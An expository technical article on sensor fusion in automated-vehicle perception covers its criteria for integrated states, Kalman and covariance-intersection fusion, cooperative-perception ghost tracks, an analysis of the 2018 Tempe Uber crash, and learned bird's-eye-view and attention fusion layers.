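# Integrated internal states in multi-sensor AI perception systems

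## What would count as an integrated internal state

Multi-sensor perception is the part of an automated vehicle or robot that turns readings from several kinds of sensor into an account of which objects are around it, where they are and how they move. Cars with automated driving functions often carry cameras, lidar (a laser scanner) and radar, and engineers call combining their data sensor fusion. Each kind of input is a modality. A car that handles traffic well may have one joint account of the street, or three separate accounts that are combined only when the car has to act. Its driving alone often does not show which, so we have to examine its internal variables, and for that we need a definition of an integrated state.

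### One pedestrian, three sensors

Take a van parked at the kerb and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, thirty metres ahead of an automated car.

The camera records the person's outline, clothing and posture in fine detail, which software needs to tell a pedestrian from a bollard. *Learning-Based Sensor Fusion for 3D Scene Understanding in ADAS and AD* (Mustajbasic, 2026) explains that projection onto an image permanently discards depth, so any distance software derives from a picture is an estimate, and that darkness, direct sun, bad weather and fast motion degrade the picture itself. Lidar times the return of laser pulses to locate points accurately in three dimensions, by day or night, but the points thin out with range and bad weather disturbs them. Radar directly measures range, angle and the speed at which an object approaches or recedes, and it keeps working in fog and darkness.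 However, its returns are sparse and noisy, include ghost targets from stray reflections, and carry little information about the type of object.

Radar is usually precise along the line of sight and imprecise across it, while a camera is precise across it and poor at measuring depth (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Combining the two locates the pedestrian precisely in both directions.

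### Where the streams meet

In a learned system, each sensor's raw data usually passes first through an encoder, the part of a neural network that turns the data into features. A network's activations are the numbers it computes at any layer for a given input. The fusion layer is the first layer whose output depends on more than one sensor. The fused state is the set of internal variables after that layer that later modules read. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same distinction when it compares networks of different designs. It uses one symbol each for the camera and radar representations just before their main interaction, and another for the representation after it. "Fused" here describes only where a state is in the network, not whether its contents are integrated.

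Engineers classify fusion systems by the stage of processing at which they combine sensor data. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting radar points onto the camera image with a calibration matrix, which is a common method according to *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025). It preserves the most detail but requires the most precise alignment. A rotation error of one milliradian shifts a point 100 metres away by ten centimetres. Mid-level fusion encodes each sensor's data separately and then merges the features, now often on a top-down grid around the vehicle. Late fusion runs a full detector for each sensor and merges the resulting lists of objects, so the fused state contains only the merged list. This makes it easy to test each detector alone and to keep operating when one sensor drops out. But Gammelli and colleagues note that once a detector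 has produced its boxes, there are few opportunities to recover evidence it missed.

Researchers use the labels early, mid-level and late fusion inconsistently. PointPainting, a method that attaches class scores from camera images to lidar points, counts as early fusion for some researchers and as something between early and mid-level for others. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* classifies a network that joins camera and radar features after separate encoders as late fusion, while Mustajbasic calls nearly the same design mid-level when it joins camera and lidar. We can therefore infer very little about a system's internal state from its fusion label.

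### Five criteria

The five working criteria below were assembled for this question from properties that fusion engineers already want separately. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

Shared content means that the same variables carry information from several sensors. For example, the variables that describe the strip of road beside the van should change if the pedestrian disappears from either the camera image or the lidar points. A system lacks shared content if one block of variables responds only to the camera and another only to the lidar, even if the computer stores them close together.

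Shared variables are of little use if they mix up features from different objects, so an integrated state also needs correct binding. Binding is correct when each feature, whichever sensor it came from, is assigned to the object it belongs to. A state that attached the pedestrian's motion to the van would describe a van creeping into the road and a person standing still. Sensor placement can cause such errors in practice. Mustajbasic shows a case in which the lidar beam passes over a pedestrian whom the camera records clearly, so the lidar point in the pedestrian's direction belongs to something farther away. Binding errors can also arise over time. If a second pedestrian crosses the first one's path, a tracker that simply assigns each new detection to the best-matching existing track may swap the two.

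Interaction, the hardest criterion to state, requires that the effect of one sensor's input depend on another sensor's input. Suppose that a variable in the fused state always equals g(camera) + h(radar), where g and h can be any functions. Then a faint radar return at the corner of the van adds the same amount whether the camera image shows an empty pavement or a shoulder coming into view. With interaction, the return can count as clutter in the first case and as a person in the second. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (Liang, 2024) treats interaction as a basic principle of multimodal data, in which modalities combine to produce new information for the task. One of its examples is sarcasm, which lies in the mismatch between the words and the tone of voice. Researchers have to check the criterion on the state itself, because a yes-or-no threshold at the output can make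 two sensors appear to interact even when everything before the threshold is a plain sum.

If low sun blinds the camera just after it has identified the moving object as a person, persistence requires the state to keep that information attached to the object that radar and lidar still detect. A state that reverts to "unknown moving object" fails. The case in which every sensor loses the pedestrian, such as behind a passing bus, is in one respect easier because conventional trackers already handle it. Gammelli and colleagues describe how these trackers carry the track forward with a motion model, widen its uncertainty, lower its survival score, and delete it after a set time. A tracker can do all this with a list of boxes from a single sensor, so persistence alone is weak evidence of integration.

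The last criterion, common use, is that detection, prediction and planning all read the same state. Many current designs aim at this by attaching several output modules to one grid of features. A system fails this criterion if the planner brakes for the pedestrian using a radar feed that only it receives, while the list of detected objects and the forecasts built on it omit the pedestrian. Such a failure can be deliberate and can make the car safer. The same textbook recommends a separate low-level path where the safety case demands one, and gives the example of an emergency braking system that reads raw radar.

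### Arrangements that only look integrated

A dashboard display that shows one pedestrian in one box is compatible with at least three internal arrangements that fall short of the criteria.

The simplest arrangement is a set of parallel estimates merged at the output. Each sensor has its own detector, and a final step matches and combines the results. Mustajbasic cites RadarNet, which merges lidar and radar detections in this way and needs extensive post-processing to suppress the radar's false alarms. This arrangement works poorly when every sensor has only weak evidence. If the van hides half of the pedestrian, three detectors might each be 40 per cent confident that the pedestrian is there. If each discards candidates below 50 per cent, the final step receives no detections to combine.

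Another arrangement stores the features side by side in one long vector and never combines them. If the later layers process the camera part and the radar part with separate weights, the result is two networks that share a memory, even though every diagram shows a fusion block and that block contains data from all the sensors. Adding the two parts together is not enough for interaction unless a non-linear step follows, because a weighted sum of camera and radar features is the additive form described above. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* makes the milder claim that joining features after separate encoders simplifies the design but may lose fine-grained interactions between the sensors.

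The hardest case to spot is a fused model that relies on one sensor. Its layers could combine data from all the sensors, but training has left it using, say, the camera and ignoring the rest, which is known as modality collapse. On an ordinary daytime drive, the camera is sufficient and nothing looks wrong. But at night, the model misses a pedestrian in a dark coat even though they show up clearly in the lidar data.

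### Tools for looking inside

Researchers can detect some of these arrangements from outside the system by removing or corrupting a sensor. Detecting others requires access to the activations, which researchers often analyze with three tools.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the pedestrian's distance, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations encode that quantity, but the network may not use it.

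A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can check what activates each feature, for instance whether a "pedestrian" feature responds to both lidar and camera data or only to camera data.

In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an internal activation and observe how the rest of the system responds. If they erase the representation of the pedestrian from the fused state and the car still brakes, the braking does not depend on that representation.

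### Fault-finding and the arithmetic of backups

Suppose the car brakes late for the pedestrian. With separate detectors, an engineer can replay the recording through each and find the one that failed. This is harder with a fused network. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) observes that fusion aggregates the features and obscures what each sensor contributed, which complicates both diagnosis and validation. Some faults do not belong to any one sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift positions between sensors while each sensor still appears healthy. Giving more weight to the better sensor does not fix these faults, because they damage binding, for example by placing the lidar's pedestrian half a metre from the camera's.

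The stakes are higher in safety arguments that count sensors as backups for one another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), an industry paper from Intel, explains the appeal. If two sensing channels fail independently, each with probability p, both fail together with probability p squared. If a camera-only channel and a radar-and-lidar channel each run 10,000 hours between dangerous failures, together they would run 100 million. Testing a channel to 10,000 hours is feasible, but testing to 100 million is not. Weast states that this calculation does not hold for a system that feeds all its sensors into one channel. Such a system may have redundancy, because its sensors' fields of view overlap, but it has no independent channels and would have to demonstrate the full 100 million hours as a single system.

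Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained neural networks on small academic image sets, using separate training data, architectures and starting weights. The errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60. Feeding the networks different two-dimensional projections of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently, but still did not achieve most of the hoped-for saving in test data. These are toy problems, so the figure should not be applied to real cars. Even a weak correlation matters, though, because the chance of a joint failure is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each channel's chance of failure and ρ is the correlation. In Weast's example, a correlation of just 0.01 reduces the 100 million hours to about one million. A correlation of 0.60 reduces them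 to roughly 17,000, less than twice what one channel achieves alone.

Real sensors have shared weaknesses too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) says that algorithms sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, which makes radar and lidar more likely to miss the same object. The parked van and a pedestrian who has stopped beside it are both stationary objects. For this reason, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) permits separate validation targets for redundant channels only after an analysis of their independence. Each sensor also covers only part of the task. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) adopts the term "incomplete multisensor redundancy" for sensors that each preserve a different part of the required information, and recommends judging a design by the capabilities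 and failure conditions it covers instead of by the number of sensors. On a foggy night, the radar may still detect something moving beside the van, but it is a poor backup for the camera in identifying that object as a person.

The more fully a state meets the five criteria for integration, the more its modules depend on the same variables, and the weaker the case for multiplying failure rates as if the sensors failed independently.

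## Combining separate estimates from each sensor

Late fusion is the modular design in which each sensor has its own detector. Its mathematics is older than deep learning and simple enough to check by hand against the five criteria.

### From detections to a track

Each sensor's detector first reports the objects it has found, with a position and an error estimate for each. Software then converts the reports to a common clock and a common coordinate frame, because a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and its sensors sit at different points on the body. Next, an association step matches reports of the same object. Finally, a filter uses the matched reports to update the object's track, a running record of its position, velocity and class and the uncertainty of these estimates. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues,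 2026) describes a version in which each sensor runs its own filter first, and a central step then matches and merges the resulting tracks.

The usual choice is the Kalman filter, which alternates between predicting and updating. To predict, it moves the track forward by velocity times elapsed time and increases the uncertainty, since the object may have turned or changed speed. To update, it averages the prediction with the new reading and weights each by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same distance, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and independent errors, the result is

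x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), with variance σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Suppose the camera estimates that the pedestrian beside the van is 30 metres away, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the lidar estimates 29 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Each estimate is weighted by the inverse of its variance, so the camera's weight is 1/4 = 0.25 and the lidar's is 1/0.25 = 4, sixteen times as large. The fused distance is (0.25 × 30 + 4 × 29) / 4.25 = 29.06 metres, with a standard deviation of √(1/4.25) = 0.485 metres. Adding the camera therefore reduces the standard deviation by about 1.5 centimetres compared with the lidar alone.

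The fused distance has shared content, because it changes if either reading changes. It has no interaction, because the weights depend only on the stated variances, which makes it the sum of a camera term and a lidar term. The uncertainty doesn't depend on the readings either. If the lidar had reported 20 metres, the formula would have given 20.59 metres with the same standard deviation of 0.49, even though the sensors would have disagreed by ten metres.

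Trackers guard against this with a gate, a limit on how far a reading may lie from a track and still count as the same object. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √4.25, or about 2.1 metres. A one-metre gap is unremarkable, but a ten-metre gap is almost five standard deviations, so a tracker with a limit of three would start a second track. The modular design therefore contains some interaction, since the camera's report determines what the tracker does with the lidar's, but this interaction is limited to a yes-or-no decision, usually based on distance alone.

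### What a finished estimate leaves out

Weak evidence that falls below a detector's threshold never reaches the filter, as in the earlier example of the half-hidden pedestrian. Information is also lost when every detector succeeds. A person 1.2 metres tall at 20 metres and a person 1.8 metres tall at 30 metres appear the same height in an image. If the image features were still available, a lidar range of 20 metres would show that the person is probably a child. Once the camera's detector has reported "adult, 30 metres", the filter can correct the distance, but it cannot revise the label.

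The report also omits details that would help with matching, such as the colour of a coat or the shape of a cluster of lidar points, unless the designers add fields for them. It doesn't include the reasons for its errors either. Two filters that follow the same pedestrian with the same motion model will both be wrong when she suddenly stops, even if their sensors have nothing in common. The variances they report don't reflect this shared error, although the averaging formula assumes there is none.

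### When the matching goes wrong

Binding depends almost entirely on the association step. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, describe three common methods. The Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch, measured for instance by distance. Auction algorithms use rounds of simulated bidding to find the best set or one close to it. Greedy methods repeatedly take the closest remaining pair, which is fast but can rule out a better overall match.

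Suppose two pedestrians stand three metres apart, with positions measured along the line between them. The camera reports them at 0 and 3 metres, but a calibration fault shifts the lidar by two metres, so it reports them at 2 and 5. A greedy method first pairs the camera's 3 with the lidar's 2, because they are only a metre apart. The camera's 0 and the lidar's 5 are left five metres apart, so if the gate is four metres, they become separate objects. The system then lists three pedestrians, and the middle one has the second person's appearance and the first person's lidar range. The Hungarian algorithm would have paired 0 with 2 and 3 with 5, for a total distance of four metres instead of six, and both people would have kept their own features despite the fault.

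The opposite error merges two objects into one. When two people walk close together, the camera may detect only the nearer one and the lidar only the farther one. If both reports fall inside the gate, the filter averages them into a single person. The filter keeps only the average, so it cannot undo the merger when the two people separate, and one of them then appears as a new object with no tracking history.

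### Several computers, several lists

The modules of a single robot run on different schedules. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a drone detects objects about 30 times a second, updates its 3D map twice a second and plans its path ten times a second. The planner therefore works from a fresh list of objects and a map that may be half a second old. The textbook describes such a system as a graph of components that exchange their latest outputs, and no component needs to hold the complete state.

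Cooperative perception extends the graph to several vehicles. Connected cars broadcast the objects they detect over vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radio, so an oncoming car can report the pedestrian while the van still hides her from us. Raw data or learned features would provide finer detail, but Mohammadisarab and colleagues explain that sending them would strain the limited radio spectrum, so current standards from the European standards body ETSI and the engineering association SAE have cars exchange lists of objects instead. The receiving car treats each sender as an additional sensor. Its own list is the closest thing to a joint state, and the car behind it will have a slightly different list.

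Exchanging estimates can create false confidence. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) uses the terms "double counting" and "rumor propagation" for data that circulates back to its sender. Suppose car A estimates a pedestrian's position with a variance of 1 and sends the estimate to car B. Car B cannot see her and sends the same estimate back to A, which treats it as new evidence. The averaging formula then gives a variance of 1 / (1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5. A's variance has halved even though the estimated position is the same and no sensor has taken a new reading.

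If the new estimate makes the same trip, the variance falls to 0.25, and after ten trips it is below 0.001. The standard deviation has then shrunk from one metre to three centimetres. In a real tracker the variance would not fall quite this far, because the prediction step adds some uncertainty back each time. If it did, the tracker would give a fresh lidar reading with a standard deviation of half a metre only 0.4 per cent of the weight, and it might reject the reading altogether for lying outside the gate.

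### Covariance intersection and its price

A system that recorded the history of every estimate could subtract the shared part. In a changing network of vehicles this is rarely practical. Julier and Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in 1997 for cases in which nobody knows how strongly two estimates depend on each other. Let P₁ and P₂ be the covariance matrices of the two estimates, which for a single quantity are just the variances. The method computes

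P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹ and x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂),

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, normally chosen to make the fused uncertainty as small as possible. The Kalman update adds the two inverse covariances in full. Here their weights sum to one, so an estimate that meets its own echo gains nothing. With P₁ = P₂ = 1, the result is 1 for every ω. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) uses the same pair of estimates to show how the method refuses to claim precision that it cannot justify.

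*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls an estimator conservative if the covariance it reports is never smaller than the true one. Covariance intersection is conservative even when the correlation between the incoming estimates is unknown, provided those estimates do not understate their own errors. This guarantee reduces precision. *State Estimation* (2026) describes the results as pessimistic because the method treats all the sources as totally correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain.

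How much precision covariance intersection loses depends on the geometry. For the pedestrian's range, the best ω gives all the weight to the lidar, so the result is the lidar's estimate of 29 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5. The method does better when each sensor is strong where the other is weak. Suppose a radar has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres along the line of sight and 2 metres across it, and a camera has the reverse. Covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.69 metres in both directions. The ordinary formula would give 0.49 metres, which is correct only if the errors are independent.

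Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. This does not necessarily hold for three or more estimates. Engineers who know part of the dependency structure can recover some of the lost precision. Funk and colleagues do so by replacing the single ω with several weights, so the method can treat parts of the state differently.

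### Ghosts on a simulated highway

Mohammadisarab and colleagues tested cooperative perception with covariance intersection in more than 1,000 simulations of a busy four-lane highway where half the vehicles shared their detections. Each vehicle had five sensors with a range of 200 metres. The researchers counted a surrounding vehicle as perceived if the fused list placed it within five metres of its true position. Using only its own sensors, a car perceived about 71 per cent of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other traffic blocked its view. With error-free sharing, it perceived about 98 per cent, even at long range.

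They then added noise to the measured positions at two levels. The standard deviation at 100 metres was ten centimetres at the lower level and about five metres at the higher. At the higher level, perception at close range fell to about 50 per cent without sharing and 75 per cent with it, and the fused list now contained an average of about four non-existent "ghost" vehicles per 50-metre band of distance. Even at the lower level, satellite positioning errors of two metres in the cars sending messages added about one ghost vehicle per band.

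Covariance intersection could not prevent these ghosts because it runs after the matching. It combines the tracks in a group cautiously but does not affect which tracks are in it. In their 2025 paper, Mohammadisarab and colleagues found ghosts even with low sensing noise and accurate positioning. They traced the ghosts to a rule that two tracks from the same sender may not join the same group, which seems sensible because a sender should list each object only once. But when one of a sender's tracks has joined a group, a neighbouring track from that sender may have no group left to join, so it remains on the list as a separate object.

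The same paper varied the share of connected vehicles from zero to 100 per cent. With accurate data, a share of 30 per cent was enough for a car to perceive over 88 per cent of vehicles within 300 metres. More sharing also increased the position error of nearby vehicles that the system had matched correctly, which the paper attributes to errors in the shared data. Part of the increase may come from a change in the sample, since vehicles hidden from the car's own sensors enter the average only when others report them. Satellite positioning errors lowered the detection rate by only about two per cent but produced many more ghosts, so the detection rate alone would barely reveal the problem.

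Both studies are simulations that assume perfect alignment in time and space, so they leave out one source of matching errors. The high noise level is also severe for lidar. The ghost counts are therefore a poor guide to real roads, but the mechanism does not depend on those counts.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's own data. Their report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is an unusually detailed public record of what happened inside a multi-sensor perception system.

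The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their data to classify each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", giving priority to certain sensors and to recent observations. The class determined the object's goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to follow the lane. To predict the object's path, the software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions. When the class changed, the software stopped using those positions. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

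| Seconds before impact | Classification | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | First detection; radar estimates speed | None; not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | None; treated as new, velocity unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Unavailable after the change | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | In use | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
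| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Unavailable after each change | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Unavailable after the change | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In use | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Unavailable after the change | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Unavailable after the change | In the SUV's lane; collision imminent |

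The system detected the woman in time, when the SUV was about 107 metres away, and tracked her until impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this in emergencies so that false alarms would not cause hard braking. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard just to soften a collision it could no longer prevent. The operator, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the SUV was travelling at 39 mph.

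The NTSB gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The perception failure is one part of the explanation, but it is the part that concerns integration, and it began with the second detection. The radar had already estimated the woman's speed when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, but the software apparently did not connect that estimate to the lidar's object, which it treated as new and without a known velocity. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, specifies that this was the lidar's first detection of the object.

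Because the software repeatedly lost her history, its path prediction then missed her sideways movement. That loss does not explain the prediction between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software consistently classified her as a bicycle and used her history but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal assigned to the wrong class evidently outweighed the positions in the history. Uber's designers had also given pedestrians no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although the software might still have predicted a crossing path from her measured velocity if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

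The system only partly met the shared content criterion, one of the five. It had a common list of objects and used all three types of sensor for classification, but the timeline lists either radar or lidar as the source of each classification. The system failed at binding when it did not carry the radar's speed estimate over to the object detected by lidar. The timeline shows no clear interaction, and the priority scheme suggests that the software often chose among sensors when it could have combined them. Persistence failed for the woman's motion and class, although the system kept detecting something at her position.

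Common use is harder to judge. The NTSB states in its analysis that the system perceived the pedestrian as a new object each time it changed her classification, but in describing the software it states only that path prediction no longer considered her tracking history. The fault lies in persistence if the tracker deleted her old positions, but in common use if the tracker kept them and the prediction module did not read them. In either case, the planner relied on the predicted paths, so errors in those paths affected its plans.

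A separate emergency braking system might have helped. The SUV came with one from Volvo, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

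After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps using an object's earlier positions even when the object's class changes. When the company ran the crash data through a later version, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. That version also allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk and included other changes, so the simulation cannot show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

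## How learned fusion layers combine sensor streams

Learned fusion combines the sensor streams earlier than a tracker does, while each stream is still a set of features and before a detector has identified any objects. Dworak, Komorkiewicz and colleagues (2024) note in *Cross-Domain Spatial Matching for Camera and Radar Sensor Data Fusion* that in designs that join separately encoded feature maps, the weights learned in training determine how the maps are merged. Designers write a tracker's gates and matching rules by hand, but with a learned layer we have to work out which combinations its structure allows and then look for evidence that training has produced them.

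### From pixels to a shared grid

A camera image arranges the scene by direction, in rows and columns of pixels, while lidar points have positions in metres. Some models, such as PointPainting, attach image features to individual lidar points, but this leaves most of the image unused. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5 per cent of camera features match a lidar point. The paper's model, also called BEVFusion, instead converts both streams into a bird's-eye-view grid, a top-down map around the vehicle whose cells hold learned features.

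BEVFusion makes up for the missing depth in an image with a step called lifting, which comes from *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020). For each location in the image's feature map, the network predicts a feature vector c and a probability α_d for every distance d on a fixed list. It then places a scaled copy of the vector at each distance along the line of sight:

c_d = α_d c

A pixel on the coat of the pedestrian beside the van has the appearance vector c = (4, 2) and probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for distances of 10, 20 and 30 metres. Multiplying c by each probability gives copies of (0.4, 0.2) at 10 metres, (2.8, 1.4) at 20 metres and (0.8, 0.4) at 30 metres, which add up to c. The pedestrian is 30 metres away, so the network has placed 70 per cent of this vector ten metres too close.

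BEVFusion uses 118 distances, from 1 to 60 metres in half-metre steps, which for six cameras gives about two million scaled copies of camera features per frame. The model assigns each copy to a grid cell, typically 0.4 metres wide, and adds up the copies in each cell regardless of height. The lidar encoder fills a matching grid. The model then concatenates the camera and lidar features in each cell and applies several convolutional layers, which compute a cell's new features from the old features of that cell and its neighbours. Liu and colleagues added these layers to compensate for small misplacements caused by inaccurate depth. Separate output modules for detecting objects and mapping the road surface can then use the fused grid.

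### What a shared cell guarantees

If the depth estimates and calibration are right, camera and lidar features from the same place end up in the same cell. Later layers can then easily combine them, and location alone solves much of the binding problem.

In the worked example, the network has little opportunity to combine the pedestrian's lidar and camera features. The cell at 30 metres contains her lidar features and a fifth of her camera features, but most of her camera features are in a cell at 20 metres, where the lidar detected nothing. The two cells are 25 cells apart, and a convolution with a 3 × 3 kernel reaches only one cell in each direction. The network would need many layers, or a coarser grid, to combine their features. Even when features are placed correctly, the grid can mix up objects because it discards height. For example, a person standing under a low branch shares a cell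 with the branch.

The grid does not force the later layers to use both halves of a cell. Depending on the convolution's weights, a model with this design could still rely on the lidar alone or keep two separate representations, like the arrangements described earlier.

Liu and colleagues' results rule out the extreme cases in which their trained model relies on only one type of sensor. They tested it on nuScenes, a public dataset of street scenes from six cameras and a 32-beam lidar, and scored its road maps by the overlap between predicted and true areas. The mean score was 62.7 per cent for the fused model, 56.6 for its camera-only version and 48.6 for the best lidar-only model in the comparison. The lidar therefore contributes something that the cameras lack. But simply adding a camera term and a lidar term could produce the same gain, so these scores are evidence that the model uses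 both sensor streams, but don't show whether the streams interact.

### Detection without depth estimates

Liu and colleagues suggested that better depth estimates might improve BEVFusion further. Gunn, Lenyk and colleagues tested this in *Lift-Attend-Splat* by changing the source of the depth and measuring both depth error and mean average precision (mAP), a detection score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

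| Source of the camera's depth | Typical depth error (root mean square, metres) | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion's own estimates | 17.40 | 68.5 |
| Estimates trained on lidar depth, moderate weight | 4.77 | 68.1 |
| Estimates trained on lidar depth, very high weight | 4.55 | 64.6 |
| Separately trained estimator, then frozen | 7.87 | 67.4 |
| Lidar measurements | 0.29 | 68.4 |
| No depth; full copy at every distance | none | 68.5 |

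The model's own estimates were very poor, and correcting them almost perfectly with lidar measurements made no difference. The drop to 64.6 probably occurred because training the network to predict depth competed with training it to detect objects. Most surprisingly, the detector does just as well in the last row, where every α_d equals 1. Our pixel then puts the full vector (4, 2) into each of the cells at 10, 20 and 30 metres, so the camera features show only that a person is somewhere along that line.

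Gunn and colleagues propose that the lidar supplies the position and the later layers suppress camera features that landed in the wrong place. If so, the streams interact in these layers, and the same camera features count at 30 metres, where the lidar has returns, but not at 20 metres, where it has none. But the experiment measured only the final score, and a plain sum followed by a threshold can produce the same behaviour there. For example, if the camera adds two points of evidence for a pedestrian to every cell along the line, the lidar adds two to each occupied cell, and the detector requires three, it will report a pedestrian only in cells that get points from both sensors.

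These results are also limited to one dataset and one type of model, with a working lidar to fall back on. Gunn and colleagues cite a study that substantially improved such models by feeding lidar depth into the camera stream before depth estimation and adding depth-related training goals. Depth may therefore help when the camera encoder can use it early, even though BEVFusion's detector does not need it at the lifting step.

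### What miscalibration does to the grid

Lifting also depends on knowing exactly where each camera points. BEVFusion computes in advance which cell each copy belongs to, because the assignment changes only when the calibration does. This cuts the time for the step from 17 to 4 milliseconds. But if a knock turns a camera sideways by one degree, the model keeps using the old cells. The camera's features then land 52 centimetres to one side at 30 metres, which is more than a full cell, and more than a metre to one side at 60 metres. The pedestrian's camera features may end up on the corner of the van, while her lidar points are combined with features from the pavement behind her.

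Some detectors build the grid in the opposite direction. BEVFormer, a camera-only model, starts from a cell, projects points above it into the images and collects the features there. *NCGR* (2026) explains that an error in a camera's position or angle shifts these projected points, so the model samples the wrong part of the image and its detections get worse. One remedy is to estimate the correct alignment between camera and lidar, but this generally requires data from both sensors or a separate calibration stage. Other designs rely less on precise geometry.

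Ordinary benchmark scores reveal little about this weakness. *GraphBEV* (2024) points out that researchers typically test BEVFusion on clean datasets such as nuScenes, where misalignment is rare. GraphBEV corrects local errors while building the camera's grid, and its training adds artificial offsets between the two grids. The follow-up, *GraphBEV++* (2026), also distinguishes local errors, which arise when individual features are projected, from misalignment of the whole grid.

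A convolution can correct a constant offset between sensor streams with fixed weights, for example by reading the camera's features one cell to the left. To correct an offset that varies between training examples, the network has to compare the streams and adjust one where they disagree, which is an interaction in the strict sense. But a network can also become less sensitive to offsets by giving the camera less weight, so robustness to miscalibration is only suggestive evidence of integration until researchers rule that out.

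### Fusion by attention

Attention lets a network choose, for each feature, which other features to read. It works on tokens, which are feature vectors that each describe one patch of an input. If the matrix F holds one token per row, the layer multiplies it by three learned matrices to obtain queries Q, keys K and values V, and computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √D_k) V

where D_k is the length of a key. Each query describes what a token is looking for and each key what a token offers. The product QKᵀ gives every pair of tokens a score, and the softmax turns a token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the average of all the values under those weights.

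Suppose the layer compares a lidar patch at the corner of the van with two image patches, one showing a shoulder and the other empty pavement. If the lidar patch contains a return, the scaled scores might be 2 for the shoulder and 0 for the pavement, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Without a return, both scores might be 0 and both weights 0.5. The image is the same in both cases, but the lidar return raises the shoulder patch's contribution from 50 to 88 per cent of its value.

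Gunn and colleagues replace the depth estimate with attention. Each column of an image corresponds to a line of cells on the grid. In their model, Lift-Attend-Splat, the lidar features along that line act as queries, and the image features in the column supply the keys and values. Ordinary lifting divides each camera feature among distances because the depth probabilities add up to one. In Lift-Attend-Splat, the attention weights add up to one over the heights in the column, so the same image feature can contribute fully at several distances.

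The model scored 71.2 mAP on the nuScenes validation set, compared with 68.5 for BEVFusion, and its largest gains were on small and distant objects. Gunn and colleagues also used a different camera encoder and images with about twice as many pixels, so the figures do not isolate the effect of attention.

They then looked at which pixels most influenced a detection. The model trained on cameras alone used pixels from the whole object, while the one trained on cameras and lidar relied mainly on the upper part of nearby objects. They interpret this as the camera complementing the lidar's coverage. The pattern was weaker for distant objects and for those with few lidar points, such as pedestrians. This is good evidence that training with lidar changes what a model takes from the camera, but weaker evidence of interaction, because it compares two trained models rather than one model's responses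 to different lidar readings.

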